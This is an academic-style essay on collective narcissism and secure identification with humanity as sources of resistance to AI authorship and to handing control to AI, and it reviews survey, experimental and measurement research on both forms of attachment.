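# Collective narcissism and secure identification with humanity in attitudes to AI authorship

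## Two kinds of attachment to a group and the question about AI

Social psychologists distinguish two kinds of attachment to a group. Collective narcissism is the belief that one's group is exceptional and entitled to special treatment but that others do not sufficiently recognise it. Secure identification is a confident, positive attachment to the group that does not depend on outside recognition. Most of the research concerns nations, but the distinction may also apply to humanity as a whole, now that people argue about which work and decisions humans should hand over to artificial intelligence. If resistance to AI comes from collective narcissism about humanity, that may be a reason to discount it, but the same reason may not apply to resistance that comes from secure identification.

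### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report on a disagreement among AI executives. Mills wrote that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person), and in many cases should. By her account, they argue that people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Similarly, they argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

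Others in the industry objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Maryland governor Wes Moore cited the Book of Genesis, saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that he called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that a society should not give up its legitimacy or self-determination to become safer or more efficient, and complained that the Axios report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a particular task from beginning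 to end. Axios stood by its reporting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had previously said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from plainer statements by other Anthropic leaders.

"Handoverism" had by then become the usual name for the disputed view. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a version in which humanity survives in comfort but cedes control of its future to a godlike AI. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander in its favour. He would rather let such a system choose its own direction and humanity's if people had built it and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were good. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish the benevolence he assumes.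 Even if they could, she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

### Works and the future

"AI authorship" has two meanings here. AI authorship of works means that AI made a particular text, picture or piece of music. AI authorship of the future means that AI, rather than people, makes the decisions that set the course of civilisation. Teslo and Alexander are arguing about authorship of the future, whereas someone who winces at a machine-written poem is reacting to authorship of a work.

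Reactions to AI authorship and to AI power can feel alike. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes attending a talk he had wanted to hear and seeing that Claude had obviously written the speaker's slides. He reports the same feeling on reading Alexander's proposal, and again when a friend prompted Claude to a world record in a computer-assisted run of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run. The slides and the record are works, or close to it, while Alexander's proposal concerns the government of the universe. Many readers will recognise Zhou's feeling, but having it in all three cases does not mean that the same reason supports it in each. A person may object to the slides because the speaker skipped the thinking or hid who did it. Neither objection bears on whether an AI should hold power over people who never agreed to it.

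A person can also accept AI authorship and oppose rule by AI. Amodei's list of tasks that AI might do from start to finish includes driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, which counts as a work in the sense used here. He thinks more autonomy for AI is clearly desirable in many such cases, but he opposes letting it govern society.

That line is less certain to hold in practice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through small steps, without a sudden takeover. They expect voting and consumer choice to lose some of their power as AI replaces human labour and thought in these systems. If they are right, enough delegated tasks could add up to AI authorship of the future without anyone having chosen it. Creative works would contribute, since they make up much of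 culture. People who care about the future therefore have some reason to pay attention to whether humans or AI write songs. But this does not make a dislike of AI songs evidence of how someone would judge AI government, and psychologists' experiments so far have dealt far more with pictures than with government.

### Why people care how their group ranks

Research on both forms of attachment builds on social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in Britain in the 1970s. They proposed that people sort themselves and others into groups, see some of those groups as part of who they are, and draw part of their self-esteem from them. The theory calls the groups people identify with in-groups and the rest out-groups. Because there is no absolute measure of a group's worth, members judge their group by comparing it with others, and they want it to compare well.

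Even a trivial distinction can lead people to favour their own group. In experiments published in 1971, Tajfel and his colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they belonged to one of two groups based on, for example, whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys he could not identify. The boys favoured their own group, and they often gave it a smaller total in order to widen its lead over the other group.

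According to the theory, people whose group compares badly with another can leave the group, compete harder, or switch to a more flattering comparison. People cannot leave humanity, so if AI counts as an out-group, which the theory does not settle, they can either contest the machine's achievement or decide that some other quality, perhaps warmth, matters more.

The theory also led researchers to expect that people with low self-esteem would disparage out-groups to feel better, but the evidence for this was patchy. Golec de Zavala, Dyduch-Hazar and Lantos (2019), in *Collective Narcissism*, call the link "elusive" and note that how strongly people identify with a group is, on average, almost unrelated to their hostility towards outsiders. One explanation is that "identification" had covered different kinds of attachment, which relate to this hostility in opposite ways. Cichocka (2016), in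 *Understanding defensive and secure in-group positivity*, combines social identity theory with older psychoanalytic ideas about idealising a group, and distinguishes a defensive regard for the group from a secure one.

### The resentful and the secure attachment

The term collective narcissism goes back to the Frankfurt School social theorists Theodor Adorno and Erich Fromm. Golec de Zavala and colleagues use the term without the psychoanalysis. They mean a belief, which a person can hold more or less strongly, that centres on resentment over the group's greatness going unrecognised. It hardly matters whether the group is supposed to be great because of its military might, God's love, exceptional suffering or even exceptional tolerance.

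Collective narcissism differs from nationalism, which on these definitions is a wish for one's country to dominate others. Collective narcissists want others to acknowledge what their group is due, and they experience their own hostility as defence. Threats to the group's standing and image seem to provoke them more than threats to its welfare. In one study, Polish participants read an invented story in which Polish and British scientists discovered a chemical element together, but the British side refused to name it in Poland's honour. Participants high in collective narcissism preferred a hostile confrontation with the British team, especially if they had just read criticism of Poland from the British press. Because the quarrel was over credit for a joint achievement, it is one of the closer parallels to a dispute about AI and authorship, though the rivals were other people.

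Secure identification lacks the grievance found in collective narcissism. Researchers often measure it as in-group satisfaction, meaning pride and gladness in belonging to the group, after statistically removing what it shares with collective narcissism. Both attachments include a good opinion of the group, and many people have some of each. Golec de Zavala and colleagues compare them to narcissism and self-esteem in an individual, where only narcissism depends on recognition from others.

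The two kinds of attachment also seem to have different origins. Marchlewska, Cichocka and colleagues (2020), in *Superficial ingroup love?*, trace collective narcissism to frustrated personal needs and secure identification to satisfied ones. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,007 Polish adults. People who felt little control over their own lives tended to score higher on collective narcissism, which in turn was associated with defending Poland's image, cooler attitudes to outsiders and, more surprisingly, less loyalty to Poland. A high sense of control was associated with secure identification, greater loyalty and warmer attitudes to outsiders. Cichocka et al. (2017) likewise argue that lacking control feeds the defensive attachment and having it can foster the secure one. A survey like the Polish one shows which traits occur together, but it is weaker evidence about which came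 first.

The same distinction can apply when the group is humanity rather than a nation. Two invented people, Ruth and Anil, would both vote against giving an AI system authority over government. Ruth thinks of humans as the species that built the cathedrals and worked out the laws of physics, and she resents hearing engineers describe it as a stage on the way to something better. She would see a handover as the final insult. Anil also likes being human and is proud of much that humans have done, but it does not trouble him when a machine does some of it better. He opposes a handover because he thinks people should decide how they live, even when they decide badly.

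A survey that asked only how they would vote would put Ruth and Anil in the same group, and telling them apart would require changing the circumstances. Lavish public tribute to human genius would make a handover somewhat less upsetting for Ruth but would make no difference to Anil. Ruth also resents it when an AI system solves a famous problem in mathematics, while Anil finds the news interesting.

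Public statements rarely settle which of the two a person resembles. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that he despised the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Primacy can mean the highest rank, which is Ruth's concern, or the final say, which is Anil's. Moore's "dominion" is a claim to the right to rule, which is closer to the nationalist's wish for dominance than to a complaint about recognition. Altman's sentence about agency fits Anil's concern, but it could also serve a company's interests. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything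 different, as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026).

Moving the idea from nations to the species raises a harder problem. Collective narcissism needs somebody who withholds recognition. Researchers have studied it in religious and ethnic groups, football supporters, students of one university and the citizens of a made-up country. All of these groups have outsiders whose opinion might matter, but humanity has none. Ruth might resent the machines, but it is unclear whether a machine's opinion of humans could count as a slight. If she resents the engineers instead, the offenders belong to the group they offend. The definition can be broadened to include her, but findings about Poles and Britons may not apply to her case.

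### Debunking a belief

A debunking argument is an argument that a person's belief is unjustified because of where it came from. Its causal premise is that a certain process produced the belief. Its epistemic premise is that this process does not track the truth, meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.

Suppose a man grew up opposite a football ground and believes that its club is the best in the country. If his parents had bought a house opposite another ground, he would believe the same of that club. Where his parents bought a house is no guide to how good the nearby club is, so his belief is unjustified, though it may still be true. If he also follows the results, this argument no longer holds, because his belief then rests partly on evidence of how well the club plays.

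Debunking arguments apply only to beliefs. Anil's gladness at being human is neither true nor false, so they cannot undermine it. If his secure attachment avoided debunking for that reason alone, that would show little. He and Ruth both believe that AI authorship of the future would be wrong, so the useful test is whether this belief withstands debunking better when it comes from his attachment than when it comes from hers.

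Put in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. Resistance to AI authorship comes in two forms, a defensive one that springs from collective narcissism about humanity and a secure one that springs from secure identification with humanity.
2. The defensive form has an origin that discredits it, because a need to see one's group admired does not track the truth about who should write books or direct civilisation.
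3. The secure form has no origin that discredits it.
4. So the secure form survives debunking, even if the defensive form does not.

The third step matters most to the argument and has the least support. A satisfied need is no better a guide to who should govern than a frustrated one. A sense of control over one's life may make a person calmer and kinder to strangers without making that person right about AI. Defending the step would require showing that people like Anil reach their view in a better way, for instance by weighing consent and self-government, and that their attachment does not simply determine the conclusion in advance. Tribalism, the tendency to favour one's own group whatever the group, might explain both attachments, and the philosopher François Jaquet has argued that it undermines the case for favouring humans in general. Teslo herself allows that some people who want humanity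 preserved may be moved by "an atavistic attachment to our own kind".

Even if the fourth step held, it would not show that Anil is right. Alexander could accept that nothing in Anil's psychology discredits his view and still maintain that a benevolent superintelligence would choose better. Before the argument gets that far, the first step needs evidence that a questionnaire can detect a difference between Ruth and Anil.

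## The Collective Narcissism Scale and the surveys that set it apart from secure identification

Psychologists measure collective narcissism directly with its own questionnaire, but they have usually estimated secure identification as the regard people have for their group after accounting for collective narcissism. The evidence that collective narcissism is hostile is therefore more direct than the evidence that secure identification is benign.

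### Nine statements about a group

Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and colleagues introduced the Collective Narcissism Scale in 2009 in *Collective Narcissism and its Social Consequences*. Golec de Zavala notes in a later book that most psychological research on the subject still builds on that work. The researchers adapted existing questionnaires about individual narcissism by replacing the self with the group. For example, a statement about insisting on the respect one is owed became a statement about insisting that one's group get the respect it is owed. They left out statements about enjoying one's reflection in the mirror because these had no sensible group version.

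This gave them 23 candidate statements. In late 2005 they asked 263 students at an American university to think of their nation and rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). They kept nine statements for the final scale, including "My group deserves special treatment", "Not many people seem to fully understand the importance of my group", and one about anger when others criticise the group. One statement is scored in reverse, so people who agree that they don't mind when others overlook the group's achievements get a lower score.

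The researchers dropped "My group is extraordinary" and a statement about loving the group almost as much as oneself. Both fitted the rest of the scale just as well as one of the items they kept did, but the experts they consulted thought them too close to existing measures of national pride. As a result, most of the scale is about respect, recognition and what the group is owed, and a person who only thinks highly of the group has little reason to agree with those items. The main exception is the statement that the world would be much better if the group had a major say in it. Someone could believe that without any grievance, and it is an odd item when the group is humanity.

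Answers to the nine items were consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was .86 in the American sample, .84 in Britain and .74 in Poland. The British figure comes from only 47 students, which is very few for this kind of analysis.

A new scale also has to measure something that older scales miss. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Among the American students, collective narcissism correlated at .49 with identification with the nation and at .58 with blind patriotism (supporting one's country right or wrong). It correlated at .53 with social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy among groups) and at .38 with right-wing authoritarianism. Despite these sizeable overlaps, when Golec de Zavala and colleagues put all of these traits into one model, collective narcissism still helped to predict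 support for military aggression, a sense of threat from abroad and unwillingness to forgive other groups. National identification predicted none of these in the same model.

Collective narcissism is also distinct from individual narcissism. Among 92 British students, the traits correlated at just .27. Of the two, only individual narcissism predicted quarrelsomeness and aggression towards other people in daily life.

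### Groups other than nations

The same British students, 48 of them Black and 44 White, answered the scale with their ethnic group in mind. Among the Black students, higher collective narcissism was associated with a stronger belief that British society deprives Black people and with less warmth towards White people. Among the White students, it was associated with rejecting that belief and with less warmth towards Black people. Collective narcissism thus predicted opposite opinions in the two groups, each favouring the group that held it, which is a reason not to treat the scale as a measure of one political outlook.

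In a Polish sample, the researchers asked students to read the items and decide whether they could think of any group that the items fitted. The students named Poles, Catholics, students at a private university, and people of lower social status, but none of them is reported to have named humanity.

Golec de Zavala (2024), in *Authoritarians and revolutionaries in reverse*, treats collective narcissism as possible in any in-group. Humanity is a hard test of that claim because it has no human outsiders. Golec de Zavala et al. (2019) describe collective narcissists as wanting their group to stand out favourably from other groups and worrying that it will not. When the group is humanity, the comparison must be with animals, machines or something else that is not a person. The national and ethnic samples cannot show whether the scale's nine items remain internally consistent under such a comparison,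 so other data are needed.

### Criticism and retaliation

Collective narcissists also seem quicker to interpret ambiguous events as insults to their group. In 2006, Golec de Zavala and colleagues asked 202 Mexican students about the wall the United States was building along the border. Students higher in collective narcissism more often saw the wall as an insult to Mexico, though it could also be seen as a matter of immigration policy. Seeing it as an insult statistically accounted for their greater support for a boycott of American products. Students high in authoritarianism or social dominance orientation were less inclined to see an insult or to boycott.

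An AI system that outperforms people is similarly ambiguous, since its makers may not intend it as a comment on human worth. If the Mexican finding carried over, people high in collective narcissism about humanity would be the most likely to take it as one.

In *Collective Narcissism Moderates the Effect of In-Group Image Threat on Intergroup Hostility* (2013), Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and Iskra-Golec report four experiments on what triggers the hostility. They first measured participants' collective narcissism, then randomly assigned them to read either criticism or praise of their group. They then measured hostility towards the critic's group and towards a group that had said nothing.

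In the first experiment, 134 American adults read a comment on the Iraq war supposedly written by a British exchange student. One version accused Americans of invading on the basis of a lie, and the other credited them with bringing freedom. Participants then rated how much they wanted to confront or oppose British people and Germans. Among those who read the criticism, each extra point of collective narcissism was associated with about a third of a point more hostility to the British, on a six-point scale. Among those who read the praise, collective narcissism was not reliably related to hostility to the British. The criticism did not change the relation between collective narcissism and hostility to Germans.

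Confronting a critic may be reasonable, so the second experiment used harsher measures. The student now called Americans either materialistic, arrogant and ignorant, or friendly and hard-working. The 108 American participants rated how much they wanted to hurt, injure or humiliate British people and New Zealanders. Again, collective narcissism predicted hostility to the British after criticism but not after praise. Hardly anyone wanted to injure anybody, and the average answer was 1.3 on a scale where 1 meant "not at all".

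The third experiment, with 117 Polish students, used the dispute over naming a chemical element. The students first read either that the British thought badly of Poles because of Polish anti-Semitism around the Second World War, or that they thought well of Poles because Poles had helped Jews. The rival chemists in the dispute were either British, as in the version described earlier, or Austrian. Collective narcissism predicted hostile tactics, such as deceiving the other side or damaging its reputation, when students had read the British criticism and the rivals were British. It did not predict these tactics when the rivals were Austrian.

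In the fourth study, 80 students at a Warsaw psychology school believed they were judging a real competition for research money. In one version of its application, a team from the University of Warsaw wrote that the students' school taught less well and recruited less gifted students. In the other version, the team wrote that both institutions were excellent. After reading the insult, students higher in collective narcissism gave that team worse ratings and less money, but they did not mark down a team from Gdańsk. This study comes closest to measuring actual behaviour, because the students thought their decisions would cost the critics funding.

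The samples are small, and the key result in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance. In the third, when the researchers removed their control variables, the most hostile participants were people low in collective narcissism who had read British criticism and were dealing with Austrians. The researchers left this odd result for further study. Still, all four experiments found effects in the same direction, with different critics, different insults and two countries. Once the researchers controlled for collective narcissism, how strongly people identified with the group did not reliably change their response to criticism in any of the four.

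In the experiments, collective narcissists retaliated against those who had belittled their group and mostly left others alone. If Ruth's hostility works the same way, she should direct it at an AI company whose chief executive calls human workers obsolete, and much less at the hospital that uses software to read her scans. General opposition to every use of AI would fit this pattern poorly and might need another explanation. However, the experiments tested reactions to other people, not to machines.

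### What lies behind the resentment

In the Warsaw experiment, high scorers were more likely to report feeling personally threatened by criticism of their school, and this feeling statistically accounted for their harsher treatment of the critics. However, the researchers asked about threat only after the students had marked the teams, so some may have reported feeling threatened to justify their harshness. Also, only 37 students had read the insult.

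Adorno and Fromm thought that people idealise a group to shore up a weak sense of self, which would explain why criticism of a school feels so personal. If they were right, collective narcissism should go with low self-esteem. Golec de Zavala and colleagues found almost no correlation (.002) between the two in the American sample. However, they measured self-esteem with a single statement, "I have high self-esteem", which a boastful person and a contented one might both agree with.

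A sense of personal entitlement does not explain the attachment either. Among 148 Polish students, feeling that one deserves more than other people correlated at only .18 with collective narcissism. Collective narcissism correlated at .33 with prejudice against Jews, but entitlement was not reliably related to that prejudice.

The researchers had more success when they looked for doubts about the group. In a computer task, 262 Polish students sorted Polish symbols, foreign symbols, and pleasant and unpleasant words as fast as they could. People who are quicker when Polish symbols share a key with pleasant words supposedly have a more favourable automatic response to Poland. Collective narcissism was highest among students who spoke well of Poland in the questionnaire but showed a less favourable automatic response, and among those who thought well of Poland but believed that others did not.

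The second result was to be expected, because it is close to the definition of collective narcissism. The first is more interesting, because it fits the idea that the narcissist's outspoken regard for the group hides private doubt. But psychologists dispute what this kind of sorting task measures, and the researchers called the result preliminary. Adding both patterns to the analysis explained only 3 per cent more of the variation in collective narcissism between people.

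The Polish survey by Marchlewska and colleagues pointed to another need, for control over one's own life. Together these findings suggest that collective narcissists feel insecure and look to the group's standing for relief. Someone who wants to debunk Ruth's view of AI needs such an account for the causal premise. That account is currently less well supported than the finding that collective narcissists retaliate, because it rests on correlations, most of them modest, and none of the studies induced a need in people and then tested whether the attachment formed.

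It is also unclear how much collective narcissists benefit their own group. The same Polish survey linked collective narcissism to lower loyalty. Evidence on constructive patriotism, which involves noticing a country's faults and trying to fix them, is mixed. In the American sample it correlated at −.18 with collective narcissism, and this weak relation disappeared when the researchers controlled for blind patriotism. In a later Polish sample the correlation was .52. Collective narcissists' willingness to hear about their country's problems therefore seems to vary by country.

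### Five surveys and a hidden relation

The main evidence for separating collective narcissism from secure identification comes from Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and Bilewicz (2013), in *The Paradox of In-Group Love*. They suspected that valuing one's group and disliking outsiders had a near-zero average link because two opposite relations cancelled out.

They tested this in five surveys. The first two were of 85 Polish students and 81 British students. The third was of a representative sample of 979 adults in Poland, of whom they analysed 974. The last two were of 267 Polish students and 241 students at a London university, who answered about their university instead of their country. The measure of regard for the group and the choice of outsiders varied between surveys. For example, Polish students rated their feelings towards Jews, Germans, Arabs and Chinese people, while the London students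 rated exchange students from rival universities. In the representative sample, people said whether they would accept members of seven minorities as colleagues, neighbours or relatives by marriage.

In the first survey, the researchers scored each student on collective narcissism, collective self-esteem (here, valuing Poland and finding it important to one's identity) and out-group negativity (cold or contemptuous feelings towards the four out-groups). The first two correlated at .50. Out-group negativity correlated with collective narcissism at .26 and with collective self-esteem at −.07, which is too close to zero to count as a relation in a sample of that size.

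Multiple regression uses both scores at once to predict out-group negativity. It gives each a standardised weight, which is the change in negativity that goes with a rise of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in that score while the other stays the same. With two predictors the weights follow from the three correlations:

- Weight of narcissism: (.26 − (−.07 × .50)) ÷ (1 − .50²) = .295 ÷ .75 = .39
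- Weight of self-esteem: (−.07 − (.26 × .50)) ÷ (1 − .50²) = −.20 ÷ .75 = −.27
- Share of the variation explained, or R²: (.39 × .26) + (−.27 × −.07) = .12

The last figure matches the R² that Golec de Zavala and colleagues published. Narcissism's regression weight is larger than its simple correlation, and self-esteem, which had seemed irrelevant, now predicts warmer feelings towards outsiders. This is suppression, where leaving out either score obscures part of the other's relation to out-group negativity.

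The link between collective self-esteem and less negativity toward outsiders looks weak on its own because students who think well of Poland also tend to be more narcissistic about it. Other things equal, being one standard deviation above average in collective self-esteem goes with .27 less negativity. But such a student is also likely to be half a standard deviation above average in narcissism, which goes with about .20 more negativity (half of .39). The two nearly cancel, leaving the original −.07. Regression separates them by comparing how students feel about outsiders when they are equally narcissistic but differ in how well they think of Poland.

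The other four surveys showed the same pattern. In the table, "regard" means whichever measure of positive feeling or attachment the survey used. The weights are calculated in the same way from the correlations reported by Golec de Zavala and colleagues.

| Survey | Measure of regard | Narcissism and regard | Narcissism and negativity | Regard and negativity | Weight of narcissism | Weight of regard |
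|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 Polish students | Collective self-esteem | .50 | .26 | −.07 | .39 | −.27 |
| 81 British students | Identification with Britain | .40 | .23 | −.11 | .33 | −.24 |
| 979 Polish adults | Identification with Poland | .33 | .27 | −.04 | .32 | −.14 |
| 267 Polish students | Constructive patriotism | .52 | .21 | −.04 | .32 | −.20 |
| 241 London students | Identification with the university | .36 | .14 | −.11 | .21 | −.18 |

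No single correlation between regard and negativity was statistically significant, yet every weight in the last column was. The weights are modest. Both scores together explained between 5 and 12 per cent of the variation in out-group negativity, so most of what makes one person colder to outsiders than another lies elsewhere. (For the representative sample the paper gives 7 per cent, but its own test statistic implies 9, which is also what the correlations yield.)

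The fourth survey tested whether controlling for blind patriotism, another chauvinistic attitude, had the same effect as controlling for collective narcissism. The link between constructive patriotism and warmer feelings became statistically significant when the researchers controlled for collective narcissism, but not when they controlled for blind patriotism. When the analysis included all three attitudes, blind patriotism no longer predicted negativity. The researchers concluded that much of blind patriots' hostility may come from a wish to defend their country's image.

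The London survey is the most relevant to applying these findings to humanity as a whole. Attachment to a university is far less emotional than attachment to a nation, yet the same pattern appeared, though more weakly, so the result is less likely to depend on the particular history of Poles and Germans. However, the survey still compared groups of people competing for the same kind of standing.

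### A kind of person or a remainder

Statisticians call this kind of subtraction partialling. Golec de Zavala and colleagues describe the remainder as a confident and unpretentious pride, but this is an interpretation, because the surveys included no question about unpretentious pride.

Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, warned against trusting such interpretations because partialling changes a variable, and it can be hard to know what the changed variable measures. They showed the problem with data on aggression and psychopathy from 696 prison inmates. One half of a standard psychopathy measure covers callousness and the selfish use of other people, and the other half covers an impulsive and antisocial way of life. The first half originally had no reliable relation to fearlessness. After they removed its overlap with the second half, higher scores went with being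 more fearful, which is the opposite of what many theories of psychopathy predict. A researcher who quoted only the convenient results from before and after the removal could give a description that fitted neither version of the scale.

Partialling changes a score more when the two measures overlap more. At a correlation of .50, as in the first Polish survey, it removes a quarter of the variation, and the remainder still correlates at .87 with the original score. At .90, it removes 81 per cent, and the remainder barely resembles the original. The remainder is also less reliable, because partialling removes real variation but leaves the random error. By Lynam and colleagues' formula, the reliability of the self-esteem score in the first survey would fall only from .86 to about .81. Partialling therefore changes scores in the collective narcissism surveys much less than in the worst cases,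 and the regard labelled "secure" in these surveys is mostly the same as ordinary regard.

That does not settle the objection. Lynam and colleagues considered suppression the most hazardous case, because the relation appears only after adjusting for another variable and so cannot belong to the original trait. They accepted that suppression can be informative, and gave the old example of a mechanical ability test for pilots. The test predicted flying performance better once researchers adjusted for verbal ability, because candidates had needed verbal skill to read the instructions. The meaning of that adjustment is clear. Where it is less clear, they advised researchers to report the original correlations alongside the adjusted ones, have a theory of why the relation was hidden, and draw conclusions about what remains of the scale after adjustment, not about the original scale.

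The 2013 surveys do well on the first two counts. Golec de Zavala and colleagues reported the original correlations and had a theory from the start. They modelled it on work by Delroy Paulhus and colleagues, who had found the same pattern in individuals. When researchers control for the other trait, self-esteem predicts less antisocial behaviour and narcissism predicts more. Lynam and colleagues cite Paulhus's work when they explain how suppression can be useful. This answers the charge that the pattern is a statistical accident, especially as it appeared in all five samples.

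They do less well on the third count, where they conclude that "people who appreciate their in-group are able to appreciate other groups". Strictly, the surveys support this only for people who appreciate their group more than others who are equally narcissistic about it. When narcissism is not held equal, people who appreciated their group more were scarcely any warmer to outsiders. Across the five surveys, the correlation between regard for the group and negativity toward outsiders averages about −.05, weighted by sample size.

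Another problem is that what remains after narcissism is removed differs from survey to survey. Constructive patriotism without narcissism is not the same thing as identification with a university without narcissism. The researchers interpret the consistent results as a sign that all their measures contain the same healthy core. That is possible, but the measures may instead contain several different things that are mildly related to goodwill and share a name because researchers isolated them by the same procedure.

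Criticism of the method has grown stronger since. Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023), in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing*, describe it as "fraught with undesirable consequences" when the predictors are correlated, as these are. *Perils of partialing* reports a more recent test, in which clinical, social and personality psychologists tried to predict how certain traits would relate to personality after partialling. Overall, they predicted badly, even though the pairs of traits included anxiety and depression, which are familiar to clinical psychologists. If they cannot say what anxiety looks like without its overlap with depression, a confident description of national pride without narcissism deserves some caution.

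The surveys did not sort people into types, but their figures give some idea of how many have a secure attachment. If both scores follow a bell curve and correlate at .50, about one person in six will be above average in regard for the group and below average in collective narcissism. Anil would be among them. Because both scores are continuous, these people are not a distinct group, and a researcher who moved the cut-off a little would get a somewhat different set of people.

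Ruth is harder to classify than she first appears because she is proud of humanity as well as resentful on its behalf. With the weights from the first survey, a person one standard deviation above average on both scores would be only slightly more negative than average about outsiders (.39 − .27 = .12). The most negative person would be high in narcissism and low in regard, demanding honour for a group he does not much like. The weight for regard may therefore partly reflect hostility among people who think poorly of their own group, as well as goodwill among those who think well of it, as Golec de Zavala and colleagues acknowledge.

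The objection to partialling weakens the case for secure identification much more than the case for collective narcissism. In all five surveys collective narcissism predicted out-group negativity before any subtraction, and in the experiments it predicted retaliation without the control variables too. The evidence that people who feel their group is denied its due are readier to strike back at critics therefore doesn't depend on partialling. These studies offer no such independent support for the benign effects of secure identification. Researchers could thus use a questionnaire to distinguish Ruth from Anil by her higher collective narcissism. To show that Anil also has a distinct attachment of his own, rather than just ordinary pride and little resentment, they would need to measure that attachment directly.

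## The Identification With All Humanity scale

McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) introduced the Identification With All Humanity scale in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*. It is a self-report questionnaire that measures how far people feel part of, and care about, all humans. High scorers tend to be more generous and less prejudiced, and a few studies suggest that AI and robots can strengthen identification with humanity. But the scale was designed to distinguish people who care about strangers abroad from people who care mainly about their own groups, and it cannot show whether someone's attachment to humanity is secure.

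### Nine questions, asked three times

McFarland and colleagues took the idea from the psychologists Alfred Adler and Abraham Maslow, who held that fully mature people care deeply about all humanity, not only their own groups. They also drew on interviews by the political scientist Kristen Monroe, in which people who had rescued Jews during the Holocaust repeatedly told her that they belonged to one human family.

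*The Effects of Personal Characteristics and Religious Orientations on Identification with All of Humanity* (Brown, 2008) lists the scale's nine questions. Respondents answer each one three times, once about people in their community, once about Americans (or their own nation) and once about people all over the world. The first four questions ask how close they feel to the group, how often they call it "we", how much they have in common with it and how far they think of its members as family. The fifth asks how much they identify with the group. The last four ask how much they care when bad things happen to its members, want to be a responsible citizen of it, believe in being loyal to it and want to help its members in need. Answers run from 1 to 5, so each group gets a total between 9 and 45.

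People who feel attached to one group tend to feel attached to others, and some people give high answers to every question. To correct for this, McFarland and colleagues use regression on the whole sample to predict each person's total for humanity from their totals for community and country. The person's score is the actual total minus the predicted total. Other researchers instead subtract the total for the country from the total for humanity.

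The choice can change who scores highest. Suppose the expected humanity total in one sample is 14 plus 0.3 times the community total plus 0.2 times the country total. Three invented respondents would then score as follows.

| Respondent | Community | Country | All humans | All humans minus country | Expected for all humans | Actual minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 40 | 40 | 38 | −2 | 34 | +4 |
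| Owen | 24 | 24 | 30 | +6 | 26 | +4 |
| Joy | 40 | 40 | 30 | −10 | 34 | −4 |

Marta's raw total for humanity is eight points higher than Owen's. Owen is eight points ahead after subtraction, and the two are equal after regression. Joy gave the same answers about humanity as Owen but scores below him on both adjusted measures because she is fonder of her neighbours and compatriots. The raw total shows how attached people say they are to humanity, while the adjusted scores show how strong that attachment is given their other loyalties. The raw total seems more relevant to the question about AI, since Joy's attachment to her town has no obvious bearing on whether she would let a machine govern it.

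Something similar happened in real data when *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (Wang and Peng, 2023) compared 137 Chinese respondents from January 2020 with 182 from June, after the outbreak of COVID-19. Average identification with China rose from 37.9 to 41.4, while the raw total for humanity did not reliably change. The subtracted score therefore fell by more than a third of a standard deviation. Anyone who looked only at that score would have concluded that the pandemic made people care less about humanity.

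### How high scorers treat other people

McFarland and colleagues ran ten studies with the scale. High scorers cared more about human rights around the world, knew more about humanitarian crises and were more willing to give to international relief, even after the researchers controlled for related traits such as empathy. Jarrett (2012), in *In search of the super-humane*, adds that high scorers valued American and Afghan lives more equally, and that members of Human Rights Watch and Church World Service, a relief charity, scored particularly high. Scores were stable over ten weeks, and friends and relatives could estimate a person's score fairly accurately.

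The scale correlates more strongly with other attitudes than with behavior. Hagel, Trutzenberg and Eid (2022), in *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity*, put its correlation with empathic concern at about .50. Its correlations with general prejudice, right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation usually lie between −.30 and −.60, and its correlation with support for a wall on the Mexican border is −.36.

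Brown asked 221 Christian students whether they were registered organ donors and how often they had given blood, volunteered, donated to charity or written to Congress about humanitarian relief. Their answers correlated at .20 with identification with humanity, so the two measures shared 4 per cent of their variance. The answers were self-reported, and the six questions had low internal consistency (alpha = .60).

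*Situational assessment of empathy and compassion* tested a video-based measure of the two traits. Among 78 people, identification with all humanity correlated .33 with having helped someone in real life, and identification with one's community correlated .25. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, so the study does not show that identification with humanity predicts helping better than identification with one's community does.

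Marsh (2023), in *Identification with All of Humanity (IWAH) Predicts Extraordinary Altruism*, compared 27 people who had given a kidney out of altruism with 56 similar people who had not. People were 80 per cent more likely to be donors for each extra point they scored on the humanity part of the scale. The sample is small, and giving a kidney might itself make a person feel closer to humanity.

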